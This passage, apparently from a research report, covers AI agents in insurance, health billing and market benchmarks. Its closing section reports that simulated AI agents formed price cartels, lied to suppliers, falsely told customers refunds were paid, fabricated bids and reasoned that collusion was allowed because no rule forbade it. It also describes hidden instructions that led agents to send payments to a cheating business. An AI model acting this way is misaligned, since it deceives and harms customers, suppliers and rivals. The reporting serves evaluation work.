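Risk-based pricing recovers the whole $180. It leaves nobody worse off than in the collapsed market, where the third group also pays $900, but each third-group customer pays $400 a year more than under compulsory cover. Total surplus is $450 under both risk-based pricing and compulsory cover, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Many people would accept the higher charge for someone who chooses to drive fast, but not for someone with an inherited illness.

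Better prediction makes risk-based pricing easier, but prediction errors also affect who buys. If a model places a first-group customer in the second group, the insurer quotes $400 and the customer goes without cover. If it places a second-group customer in the first group, the customer gets a $400 policy for $200. Agents that compare many insurers will find these underpriced policies, so each insurer may sell mostly policies it has priced too low, which economists call the winner's curse. An insurer that tests its model on a random sample of customers will miss this effect.

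### Paying customers to take care

Moral hazard means taking less care, or claiming more, because someone else bears the cost. Suppose a driver has an expected loss of $500 a year, or $300 if they slow down and put the phone away. For the driver, the inconvenience of taking this care is as bad as losing $80. Care saves $200, so it raises welfare by $120. An uninsured driver would take care, but a fully insured one would not, because they would bear the inconvenience and save nothing.

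Insurers can restore some of the incentive by covering only part of the loss. If the policy pays 60%, taking care saves the driver 40% of $200, or $80, which is what care costs. With any more cover, the driver stops taking care. But a 60% policy leaves the driver with 40% of the risk they wanted to insure.

The insurer, acting as principal, can preserve full cover by offering an agreed discount on the premium if the driver takes care. Any discount between $80 and $200 leaves both better off. At $120, the driver gains $40 and the insurer gains $80. The discount only transfers money between them, so the whole $120 increase in welfare comes from avoided accidents. An insurer that does not know the driver's $80 minimum would have to find it by trial and error, which is the problem that Helou's payment method addresses.

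In practice, the insurer sees only a signal of care, such as speed and braking data from a phone app. Suppose the app rates 90% of careful drivers as safe, but also 30% of careless ones. Care raises the chance of a discount by 60 percentage points, so the discount has to be at least $80/0.6, or about $133, to make care worthwhile. The insurer pays careful drivers $120 on average and still saves $80 on each. But one careful driver in ten gets no discount, and drivers can also earn it by switching the app off for their riskiest trips.

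Cohen, He and Liu (2026), in *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence*, combine partial cover, discounts and the decision to buy in one model. An insured customer who makes effort e faces this total cost:

premium + (c − α)e + ½γα²σ² + (1 − β) × expected loss + ½γ(1 − β)² × variance of loss

Here c is the cost of a unit of effort, α is the discount per unit of measured effort, σ² is the noise in the measurement, β is the share of the loss that the policy covers and γ is the customer's dislike of risk. The discount lowers the cost of effort from c to c − α. It also makes part of the premium depend on a noisy measurement, and the burden of that risk quadruples when the discount doubles. The last two terms are the cost of the uninsured share. Customers choose the effort that minimises the total, and buy only if that total is no higher than the cost of staying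 uninsured. The same three contract terms therefore determine how much care people take and who buys.

The model is mainly about cyber insurance, where one firm's weak security can raise its neighbours' losses. Effort is therefore an externality, and each customer's expected loss depends on everyone's average effort as well as their own. Cohen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that there is only one if this dependence is weak enough and some further conditions hold. In their numerical examples, offering two contracts instead of one raises the insurer's profit, and adding more contracts raises it only modestly. The examples don't measure welfare, and their parameters were chosen rather than taken from real policies. The same incentives arise when a firm buys insurance against its own AI agent's errors.

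### Renewal prices in the United Kingdom

Insurers also respond to customers' habits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that most home and motor insurers were identifying the customers least likely to switch and raising those customers' prices year after year, a practice known as price walking. Insurers that do this have to predict who will stay as well as who will claim. About six million customers who did not shop around could have saved £1.2 billion a year by paying the average premium for their risk, according to interim findings reported in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*.

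Much of that money was a transfer, but price walking also wasted effort. Customers had to switch or haggle regularly to avoid higher renewal prices, and insurers spent heavily on attracting them. Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has prohibited insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote the same customer as a new one.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, measured the results for the FCA. In home insurance, existing customers had paid on average £95.38 more than new ones, and this gap fell to £49.17. In motor insurance, existing customers are a much lower risk and should pay less. They had paid only £20.76 less than new customers, and this gap grew to £109.19. The averages do not adjust for risk, so the £49.17 gap in home insurance does not measure how much price walking remains. Supervisors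 who investigated suspicious patterns generally found technical pricing errors or acceptable explanations.

The effect on overall prices was smaller and less certain. Chan and colleagues estimate that the rules lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, or about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £1.7 billion for home insurance, where Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

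Insurers could still change the policies themselves. After the ban, cover limits rose, which benefits customers, but compulsory deductibles in motor insurance rose too. Average claim payments stayed stable, and Chan and colleagues could not say whether quality had improved or declined. James Daley of Fairer Finance, a consumer group, finds it strange that the FCA distances itself from the idea that its rules led insurers to reduce cover faster, since its own paper cites research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies tripled. If insurers did reduce cover in response to the rules, some customers who saved on the premium will pay for more of their losses themselves when they claim.

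The ban on pricing by loyalty would matter more if customers used AI agents to buy insurance. A customer with an agent is likely to switch whenever a better offer appears, so without the ban, insurers would have a reason to charge people without agents more.

### AI that bills and AI that denies

In American health insurance, healthcare providers and insurers already use AI on the same claims. Insurers usually pay hospitals a set amount per admission based on the diagnosis, and more if the record lists complications. They also pay more for doctors' visits billed at higher levels of complexity. A fuller record can therefore bring in more money for the same care. AI scribes listen to appointments and draft the notes, and coding tools search records for diagnoses that the hospital can bill. Insurers use AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance (prior authorization) and to review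 claims afterwards. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

There is good evidence that AI scribes raise doctors' revenue. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe at one California health system with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. The adopters' extra weekly billing was worth $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers denied their claims no more often. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed slightly more per visit. It is unclear from the study how much of the increase reflects extra care, more accurate records or upcoding, which means billing for more than the patient's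 condition justifies. Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study at several sites in which seeing more patients raised revenue by only $167 a month per clinician.

Insurers have published the main evidence of upcoding. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) studied hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from 2022 to 2025. At the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth grew most, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

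The audit is stronger evidence than the trend. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the other hospitals' rate of 7.9%, so part of their increase may have corrected earlier under-reporting. Mild anaemia may also need no transfusion. Most importantly, Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and did not measure which hospitals used it.

The national cost estimates come from the same source. In March 2026 the insurers' federation, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), estimated that about $2.3 billion in spending may be tied to aggressive AI-enabled coding. In September it estimated that its members' plans had paid an extra $942 million for similar care (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that "there may be an element of correct coding there"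 but thought upcoding was more likely.

Hospitals and their suppliers interpret the same trend differently. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that, at six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of new patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. It attributes this mostly to better records of work that doctors had previously under-billed. But the analysis has no comparison group, scribes spread widely only towards the end of the period, and the billing rules changed in 2021. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that makers of billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that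 insurers upcode too. Upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays more for sicker members.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain and finds few independent studies of the tools' accuracy (*Science & Tech Spotlight*, 2026). Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of extra visits from that of more intensive coding.

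Insurers have already responded. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically paying for many high-level visits at the rate one level lower unless the record clearly supports the claim (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). Dai and colleagues warn that if insurers lower rates for everyone, clinics that adopt scribes late will get the lower rates without ever having had the extra revenue.

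Denials also produce misleading data. *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, notes that patients and doctors appeal only 12% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 100 denials, about 10 are reversed and 88 go unchallenged. The appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest, so nobody knows how many of the 88 were wrong. Cost is one reason so few denials are appealed. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost roughly half the revenue at stake. Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on past decisions treats unchallenged denials as correct and will repeat them.

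A simple game shows why hospitals and insurers both keep buying tools. Suppose a tool costs $10 and transfers $30 to its buyer from the other side if the other side has none. If both have one, the tools cancel out. A hospital that buys alone gains $20. If the insurer already has a tool, buying one cuts the hospital's loss from $30 to $10. The hospital is better off buying in both cases, and the same is true for the insurer. Both therefore buy, and each ends up $10 worse off than if neither had. If the tool cost $40, neither would buy it. Cheaper technology can thus increase what the two sides spend on fighting over the same money.

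The workshop participants described something similar. Several had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions," said one health care provider whose review queue kept growing. Each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30. If AI halved those costs but tripled the number of rounds, the total would rise by half. PHTI reports no evidence so far that AI lowers the average cost per claim, including the cost of the tools. These are participants' accounts, though, and nobody has yet measured how many extra rounds the tools cause.

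The game also leaves out some benefits. Scribes reduce burnout among doctors, and faster approval gets patients treated sooner. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a tool that checked drug requests against the insurer's requirements reduced appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%, according to the company that ran it. That tool gave both sides the same information, whereas each tool in the game only helps one side against the other.

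### What supervisors require, and what they miss

In the European Union, several general laws apply to insurers' AI. Kurz lists Solvency II (capital requirements), the Insurance Distribution Directive (advice and product design) and the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classifies systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, which triggers requirements such as documentation and human oversight. It does not classify motor or home insurance pricing as high-risk.

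US state regulators have begun to push insurers towards stronger governance of AI. Federal rules set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage prior authorization, but Mello and colleagues note that the rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance. Another federal rule requires several kinds of government-backed plan to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days. These plans must also offer an electronic system for requests by January 2027.

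Federal policy is also encouraging AI review. The government is testing AI-assisted prior authorization for a few services in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval in advance. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair expects private insurers and state programmes to copy the approach if it becomes normal in Medicare, and wants the evaluation to include patient outcomes. The Trump administration is trying to override state AI rules, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*.

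An actuary could object that the profession has dealt with these responses for generations. Insurers use deductibles because of moral hazard, and they have long asked about age and health because of adverse selection. The UK ban supports the objection, because it applies equally to AI agents and spreadsheets, and the gap in home insurance prices roughly halved without any special rule for AI.

The objection is right about the concepts, but existing checks can miss the harm. The insurer that ended up charging $900 collects enough to pay its claims, so it satisfies a capital rule. It also predicts losses accurately, since its remaining customers lose $900 on average. Yet two-thirds of its original customers have gone without cover that was worth more to them than it cost to provide. A supervisor would see this only by looking at the people who left.

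Conduct rules can address such harms, but usually only after a regulator has found the pattern. The FCA published its final study of price walking in 2020 and its ban took effect in 2022, but agents could change prices and switch policies daily. Rules for a single firm also don't suit the billing dispute, because a hospital and an insurer can both follow every rule and still spend more on fighting each other. Some participants in the PHTI workshop suggested changing how doctors are paid instead. An insurer could offer them a lower rate in return for skipping advance review, which would save both sides the cost of the dispute.

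## Measuring welfare separately from profit and task success

A firm's profit and a benchmark's count of completed tasks both leave out what an agent's deals were worth to the people on the other side. To measure welfare, an analyst has to estimate the most each buyer would have paid and the least each seller would have accepted, and then decide how to combine their gains.

### Five measures of one price rise

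Three numbers describe a simple sale: the buyer's value (the most they would pay), the price and the seller's cost. The usual measures of welfare follow from them:

- consumer surplus = the sum of (value − price) over all sales
- producer surplus = the sum of (price − cost) over all sales
- total surplus = consumer surplus + producer surplus = the sum of (value − cost)
- Nash product = consumer surplus × producer surplus
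- welfare of the worst-off party = the smaller of consumer surplus and producer surplus

Producer surplus equals profit if the seller has no fixed costs. The price cancels out of total surplus, so it affects total surplus only if it changes which sales happen. The Nash product, from John Nash's work on bargaining, is zero if either side gains nothing, and for a given total it is highest when both sides gain equally.

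Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs the seller 20. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), and consumer surplus is (100 − p)²/2, the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price.

| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Nash product (millions) | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 2.16 | 1,200 |
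| 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 | 2.02 | 1,422 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 1.28 | 800 |

An agent told to maximise profit will raise the price from 20 to 60. Profit rises by 1,600 and consumer surplus falls by 2,400. Of that loss, 1,600 is a transfer to the seller, because buyers pay 40 more for each of the 40 units still sold. The other 800 is the surplus lost on 40 units that are no longer sold. These cost 20 each to supply and were worth 40 on average to their buyers. Total surplus therefore falls by a quarter, although the agent's performance, measured by profit, has improved.

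The Nash product and the worst-off party's gain both rise, however, because the seller earned nothing at a price of 20. Total surplus is highest at a price of 20, the Nash product at 40, and the worst-off party's gain at 46.67. Raising the price from 46.67 to 60 lowers all three welfare measures and raises only profit.

The differentiated market that Bichler and colleagues used for their pricing agents has the same structure. If its two sellers priced like a monopolist, profit would rise from 44.6 to 67.5, consumer surplus would fall from 71.5 to 32.7, and total surplus would fall by 13.7%. In two of the configurations, total surplus fell by 15% because the agents charged more than a monopolist would.

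Consumer surplus alone is also a poor guide to welfare. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulated hotel bookings under two platform rules, which barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and required them to price extras such as breakfast separately. Buyers gained 44.0 with each of the two scripted sellers tested. One seller had been offering the most valuable package and charging the buyer's full value for it. This seller lost 68.5, so total surplus fell by 24.5. The other had been forcing buyers to take extras worth less than they cost to provide. It lost 25.3, so total surplus rose by 18.7.

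Zhu and Chang first tested the rules on language-model agents of three sizes and found welfare gains of 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8. But the agents under the rules also had a better form for making offers and a better procedure for choosing among them. When all agents had the same form and procedure, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative effect was clearly different from zero.

### What the benchmarks count

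AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations, measures the welfare from each deal in several ways. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and flats, in markets ranging from one buyer and one seller to many of each. The agents also negotiate terms other than price, such as the length of a lease. A tenant who badly wants a long lease and a landlord who hardly minds can both gain by agreeing on one, whereas a change in the rent only moves money between them.

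Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the largest total gain available, which gives a buyer's share b and a seller's share s. The main score for a deal in round t is

score = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × 4bs + 10)

The two tens reward reaching a deal and reaching it efficiently, and 4bs is a Nash product scaled to run from 0 to 1. A first-round deal that captures the whole surplus and splits it 90 to 10 scores 48.8, while a deal that wastes a fifth of the surplus and splits the rest equally scores 71.2. The score therefore includes a judgment about fairness, and someone who cared only about total surplus would prefer the first deal.

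| Model | Main score (maximum 100) | b + s (1) | Nash product bs (0.25) | Worst-off party (0.5) | Nash product, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.042 |

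Gemini leads on the main score and the three standard measures. Claude trails GPT-5.4 on the main score but beats it on the other measures. Part of the reason it trails is that it ran out of time in 7.5% of negotiations, compared with 3.1% for GPT-5.4. The last column rescores the same deals assuming that each further improvement in a term is worth less than the one before, and there Claude overtakes Gemini.

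Some of these differences are too small to matter, such as the 0.8 between the main scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude, since each score varies by about a point between repeated runs. On every measure, the three proprietary models beat the two open ones but still leave a lot of value unclaimed. The average agreed deal captured between 57% and 67% of the available surplus, depending on the model. Claude came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% were both close to the maximum and reasonably even. Each model played both buyer and seller, so the scores measure how well it bargains with a copy of itself.

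Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft, measures consumer welfare only. In it, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. A customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and dishes that cost $20 on average, so the value is $40. A restaurant that offers both for $22 gives a gain of $18. One that charges $17 but has no outdoor tables gives a loss of $17, because with a fit of 0 none of the value counts. Both orders go through, so counting completed tasks would score them the same.

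Consumer welfare depended heavily on search quality. When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through results, but the proprietary models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities.

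Longer lists of results also lowered welfare. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because agents took the first offer 60–100% of the time, so contacting a poor match early often meant buying from it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare more offers before buying. The welfare measure also leaves out the businesses' gains, so a price cut that only moved money from restaurants to diners would count as an increase in welfare.

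The Social Welfare Function leaderboard tests whether a model can share out work both productively and fairly. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability, which stood in for a community of workers. Each task counts as a benefit to the worker who receives it. The score is

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

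Return on investment is the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the workers' answers. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator spreads the tasks, from 0 when everyone gets the same number to almost 1 when one worker gets them all. If k of the 12 workers share all the tasks equally, 1 − Gini is k/12.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
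| Rule: choose among the workers with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, presumably because they are averages over 63 test cases.)

Shi and colleagues multiplied the two parts so that an allocator could not score well by neglecting one of them, but the rule in the second row does so anyway. It is as unequal as giving all the work to three of the 12 workers, yet it outscores every model because its high returns make up for the inequality. Readers who find such concentration unacceptable need to see the two parts separately.

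Random choice also beats 15 of the 20 models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which were given only the last three rounds of history, while the two rules used running totals. Still, the low scores have little to do with general ability. GPT-5-High was near the top of a popular ranking of chat models and came last here. It relied heavily on the ratings the workers started with, whereas the better allocators gave more weight to results.

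### Accurate choices that leave buyers worse off

The benchmarks test agents at given prices or against fixed opponents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when sellers change their prices because shoppers use AI. Three sellers offer products of high, middle and low quality, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. Without AI, a buyer sees only the two products on a retail platform. An AI assistant can reach all three, predicts exactly what each is worth to the buyer, and shows the buyer the best two.

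The buyer then compares those two and makes a common mistake, which is to give too much weight to whatever differs more in percentage terms. In the model's equilibria with and without the assistant, that is the price. The buyer therefore counts only a fraction δ of each product's value:

perceived gain = δ × value − price

The table gives an example with made-up prices and δ = 0.5. Before the assistant arrives, the platform sells only the high- and low-quality products.

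| Product | Value | Old price | Old true gain | Old perceived gain | New price | New true gain | New perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 36 | 64 | 14 |
| Middle | 80 | – | – | – | 24 | 56 | 16 |
| Low | 40 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 32 | not shown |

At first the buyer chooses the high-quality product and gains 60. Competition from the middle product then pushes the other prices down. The assistant correctly shows the high and middle products and ranks the high one first. But the middle product now looks better to the buyer, who switches to it and gains only 56.

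When the platform sells the high- and low-quality products, Guo and colleagues prove that the assistant raises total consumer surplus wherever the model has an equilibrium with it, even when buyers like the one in the table lose. Some consumers pay less for the same product, and others move up from the low-quality product to the middle one. The platform loses because its sellers earn less and some sales go elsewhere. If the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can raise both prices. The seller of the middle-quality product may give up the customers who pay least to the low-quality product and charge the rest more.

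An agent that buys the best product directly would avoid the mistake, and at the new prices in the table it would secure the gain of 64. But prices change again once agents choose the products. Buyers who undervalue quality make sellers compete harder on price, and in the model without AI, the more buyers undervalue quality, the less they pay for the same products. An agent that values quality fully can let the high-quality seller charge more, and in some cases consumers as a group lose. These results are theorems about a simplified market in which AI knows every buyer's preferences perfectly, so they prove that such losses are possible but not that they are common.

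An experiment with a language model as the buyer weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two subscription sellers, each with three possible markups and three ways of describing the same fees. The buyer had a calculator in one condition and received the correct total for each contract in the other. It picked the best offer 84% of the time with the calculator and 69% of the time with the totals. Average consumer surplus across all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices was also higher with the calculator.

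Sellers would not use all 81 combinations equally often, so Ning worked out which patterns of choices they would have no reason to abandon. In the worst such pattern for consumers, surplus was 32.92 with the calculator and 53.06 with the totals. A few mistakes at high markups can hurt consumers a lot, because they make it profitable for sellers to charge those markups. The reversal is uncertain, because the advantage of the totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning resampled the 48 test scenarios and solved for the sellers' choices again.

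### Who gains from a stronger agent

In Project Deal, a market in which Anthropic employees traded belongings, the stronger Claude model, Opus, sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only $0.23. Each person has a reason to pay for the better agent, but once both have it, the price advantages almost cancel out, as they did for the hospital and the insurer with their billing tools.

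The gap was wider in the raw averages. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different items, so part of the difference may come from what was for sale.

Opus agents could have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, so the extra deals that Opus users made don't prove extra welfare. Comparing the total number of deals in markets with and without Haiku agents would help test this. The all-Opus market whose goods changed hands had 186 deals, slightly below the average of about 196 for the four runs, so there is no clear sign that a market full of strong agents trades more.

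The participants' judgments don't match the prices well. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps they didn't notice a loss of a few dollars. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about the price, in which case prices are a poor measure of how well the agents served them.

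### Whether welfare can be measured at all

A critic could go further and conclude that welfare has no agreed definition and that nobody can observe the preferences it is supposed to summarise. The measures imply different prices for the same market, and people's rankings of their own deals do not match the deals' financial results.

The first half of the objection is a known problem in economics. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that any AI system whose decisions affect several people has to reconcile their conflicting preferences, and that the usual method of training on human ratings largely doesn't address how. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Surplus avoids the theorem by using money to measure how strong preferences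 are, but this gives richer people more weight. Someone who can pay $100 for a medicine counts twice as much as someone who can pay only $50, regardless of who needs it more.

The Nash product avoids part of this problem. If one party's gains count double, every product doubles and the ranking of outcomes stays the same. We still have to decide who counts as a party. The price example treats thousands of buyers as one party and the seller as another, which is why a price that leaves the seller with nothing scores so low.

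One practical answer is to report several measures and limit how badly anyone may do. *Algorithmic Impact* proposes maximising the sum of people's gains subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups, and tests this on people's stated preferences about questions such as who should receive a donated kidney. In the price example, maximising total surplus while leaving the seller at least 1,000 gives a price of about 35.50. The limit is a value judgment, but stating it openly lets people debate it.

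When several measures are reported, a company can advertise whichever one makes its agent look best. Choosing the measures before the test reduces that risk. Some methods also need a single number to optimize. For example, Helou's procedure for learning payments is designed to limit welfare regret, the shortfall from the best attainable welfare.

The second half of the objection overstates how much data is needed. Suppose an analyst of the price example knows only that the seller sold 80 units at a price of 20 and 40 units at 60. The 40 units that went unsold at the higher price were worth between 20 and 60 each to their buyers. The analyst can therefore conclude that total surplus fell by between 0 and 1,600 and that consumers lost between 1,600 and 3,200, without knowing what any one of them would have paid.

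*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) applies similar reasoning to taxes on income that people earn through AI agents. Two owners can have the same income even though one's agent works more than its owner would want and the other's works less. A tax authority cannot see this mismatch, but if it can put a limit on its size, it can calculate a range for the effect of a tax change on welfare. If the range includes zero, the authority does not know whether the change helps.

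Such ranges rest on the assumption that people choose what is good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this assumption becomes fragile when AI systems shape the preferences they observe, for example by learning which emotions keep someone engaged or by making it unpleasant to leave. If an agent talks a customer into wanting something, the sale still counts as a gain in the calculation. The shopping model has a milder version of this problem, because Guo and colleagues had to decide that the buyer's undistorted valuation was the true one. More measures of surplus would not help, because they all start from the same choices. An evaluator could compare those choices with what people choose without the agent, or ask customers months later whether they are glad they made the purchase.

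Evaluators can identify some harmful acts without agreeing on a single measure of welfare, because those acts lower all of the measures. Suppose a seller's agent lies about a broken appliance that cost $30 and sells it for $50 to a buyer who gets no value from it. The seller gains $20 and the buyer loses $50. Compared with no sale, profit is higher, but consumer surplus, total surplus, the Nash product and the worst-off party's gain are all lower. Evaluators can look for such acts directly, in simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench or in markets with planted deception. Bansal and colleagues put fake awards and hidden instructions into some businesses' descriptions. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

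This test is reliable when it flags a problem, but it misses many. If the appliance works badly and is worth $40 to the buyer, the same lie costs the buyer $10 and earns the seller $20, so total surplus is $10 higher than with no sale. An evaluator who required every measure to fall would miss this fraud. The evaluator would also miss the price rise from 20 to 60, because it increased both the Nash product and the gain of the worst-off party.

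## Profit and misconduct in simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models, has AI agents run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores them only on the money they have at the end. It also reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning so that it can compare how each agent behaved with how much it earned.

The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could stay on track through a very long task. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered. Misconduct became the main interest later, when agents were making substantial profits in the simulation.

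### How the simulation works

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on factors including price, weather, season and day of the week. Andon Labs added some of the problems it had met while running real vending machines. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

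The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance after one year will count. A refund lowers that balance, so the agent has a reason to refuse one.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, as in the two-shop example. Unlike the agents in most pricing experiments, an Arena agent can propose a price to its rivals.

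Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

### Results from February to November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record in February with an average balance of $8,018, beating Gemini 3's $5,478, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.6 also formed price cartels and falsely told customers that it was paying refunds.

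Opus 4.7 earned more, $10,937, and behaved much the same. But in April it lost in the Arena to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which earned only $7,524 when run alone. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that GPT-5.5 had won cleanly while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in that comparison, but Andon Labs also uses the earlier GPT models as its example of scoring well without misconduct.

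Opus 4.8 followed in May. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", Andon Labs found no deception. The model still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether a rival could report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion", but when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment. An agent that avoids collusion because it expects a penalty may collude when it doesn't expect one.

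Claude Fable 5 returned to deception in June. For example, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it told a supplier about a lower competing quote it had invented. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is most harmful.

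In July, Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 and proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model fabricated supplier bids. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints that called for a refund but did not falsely promise to pay, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised TechCrunch's coverage.

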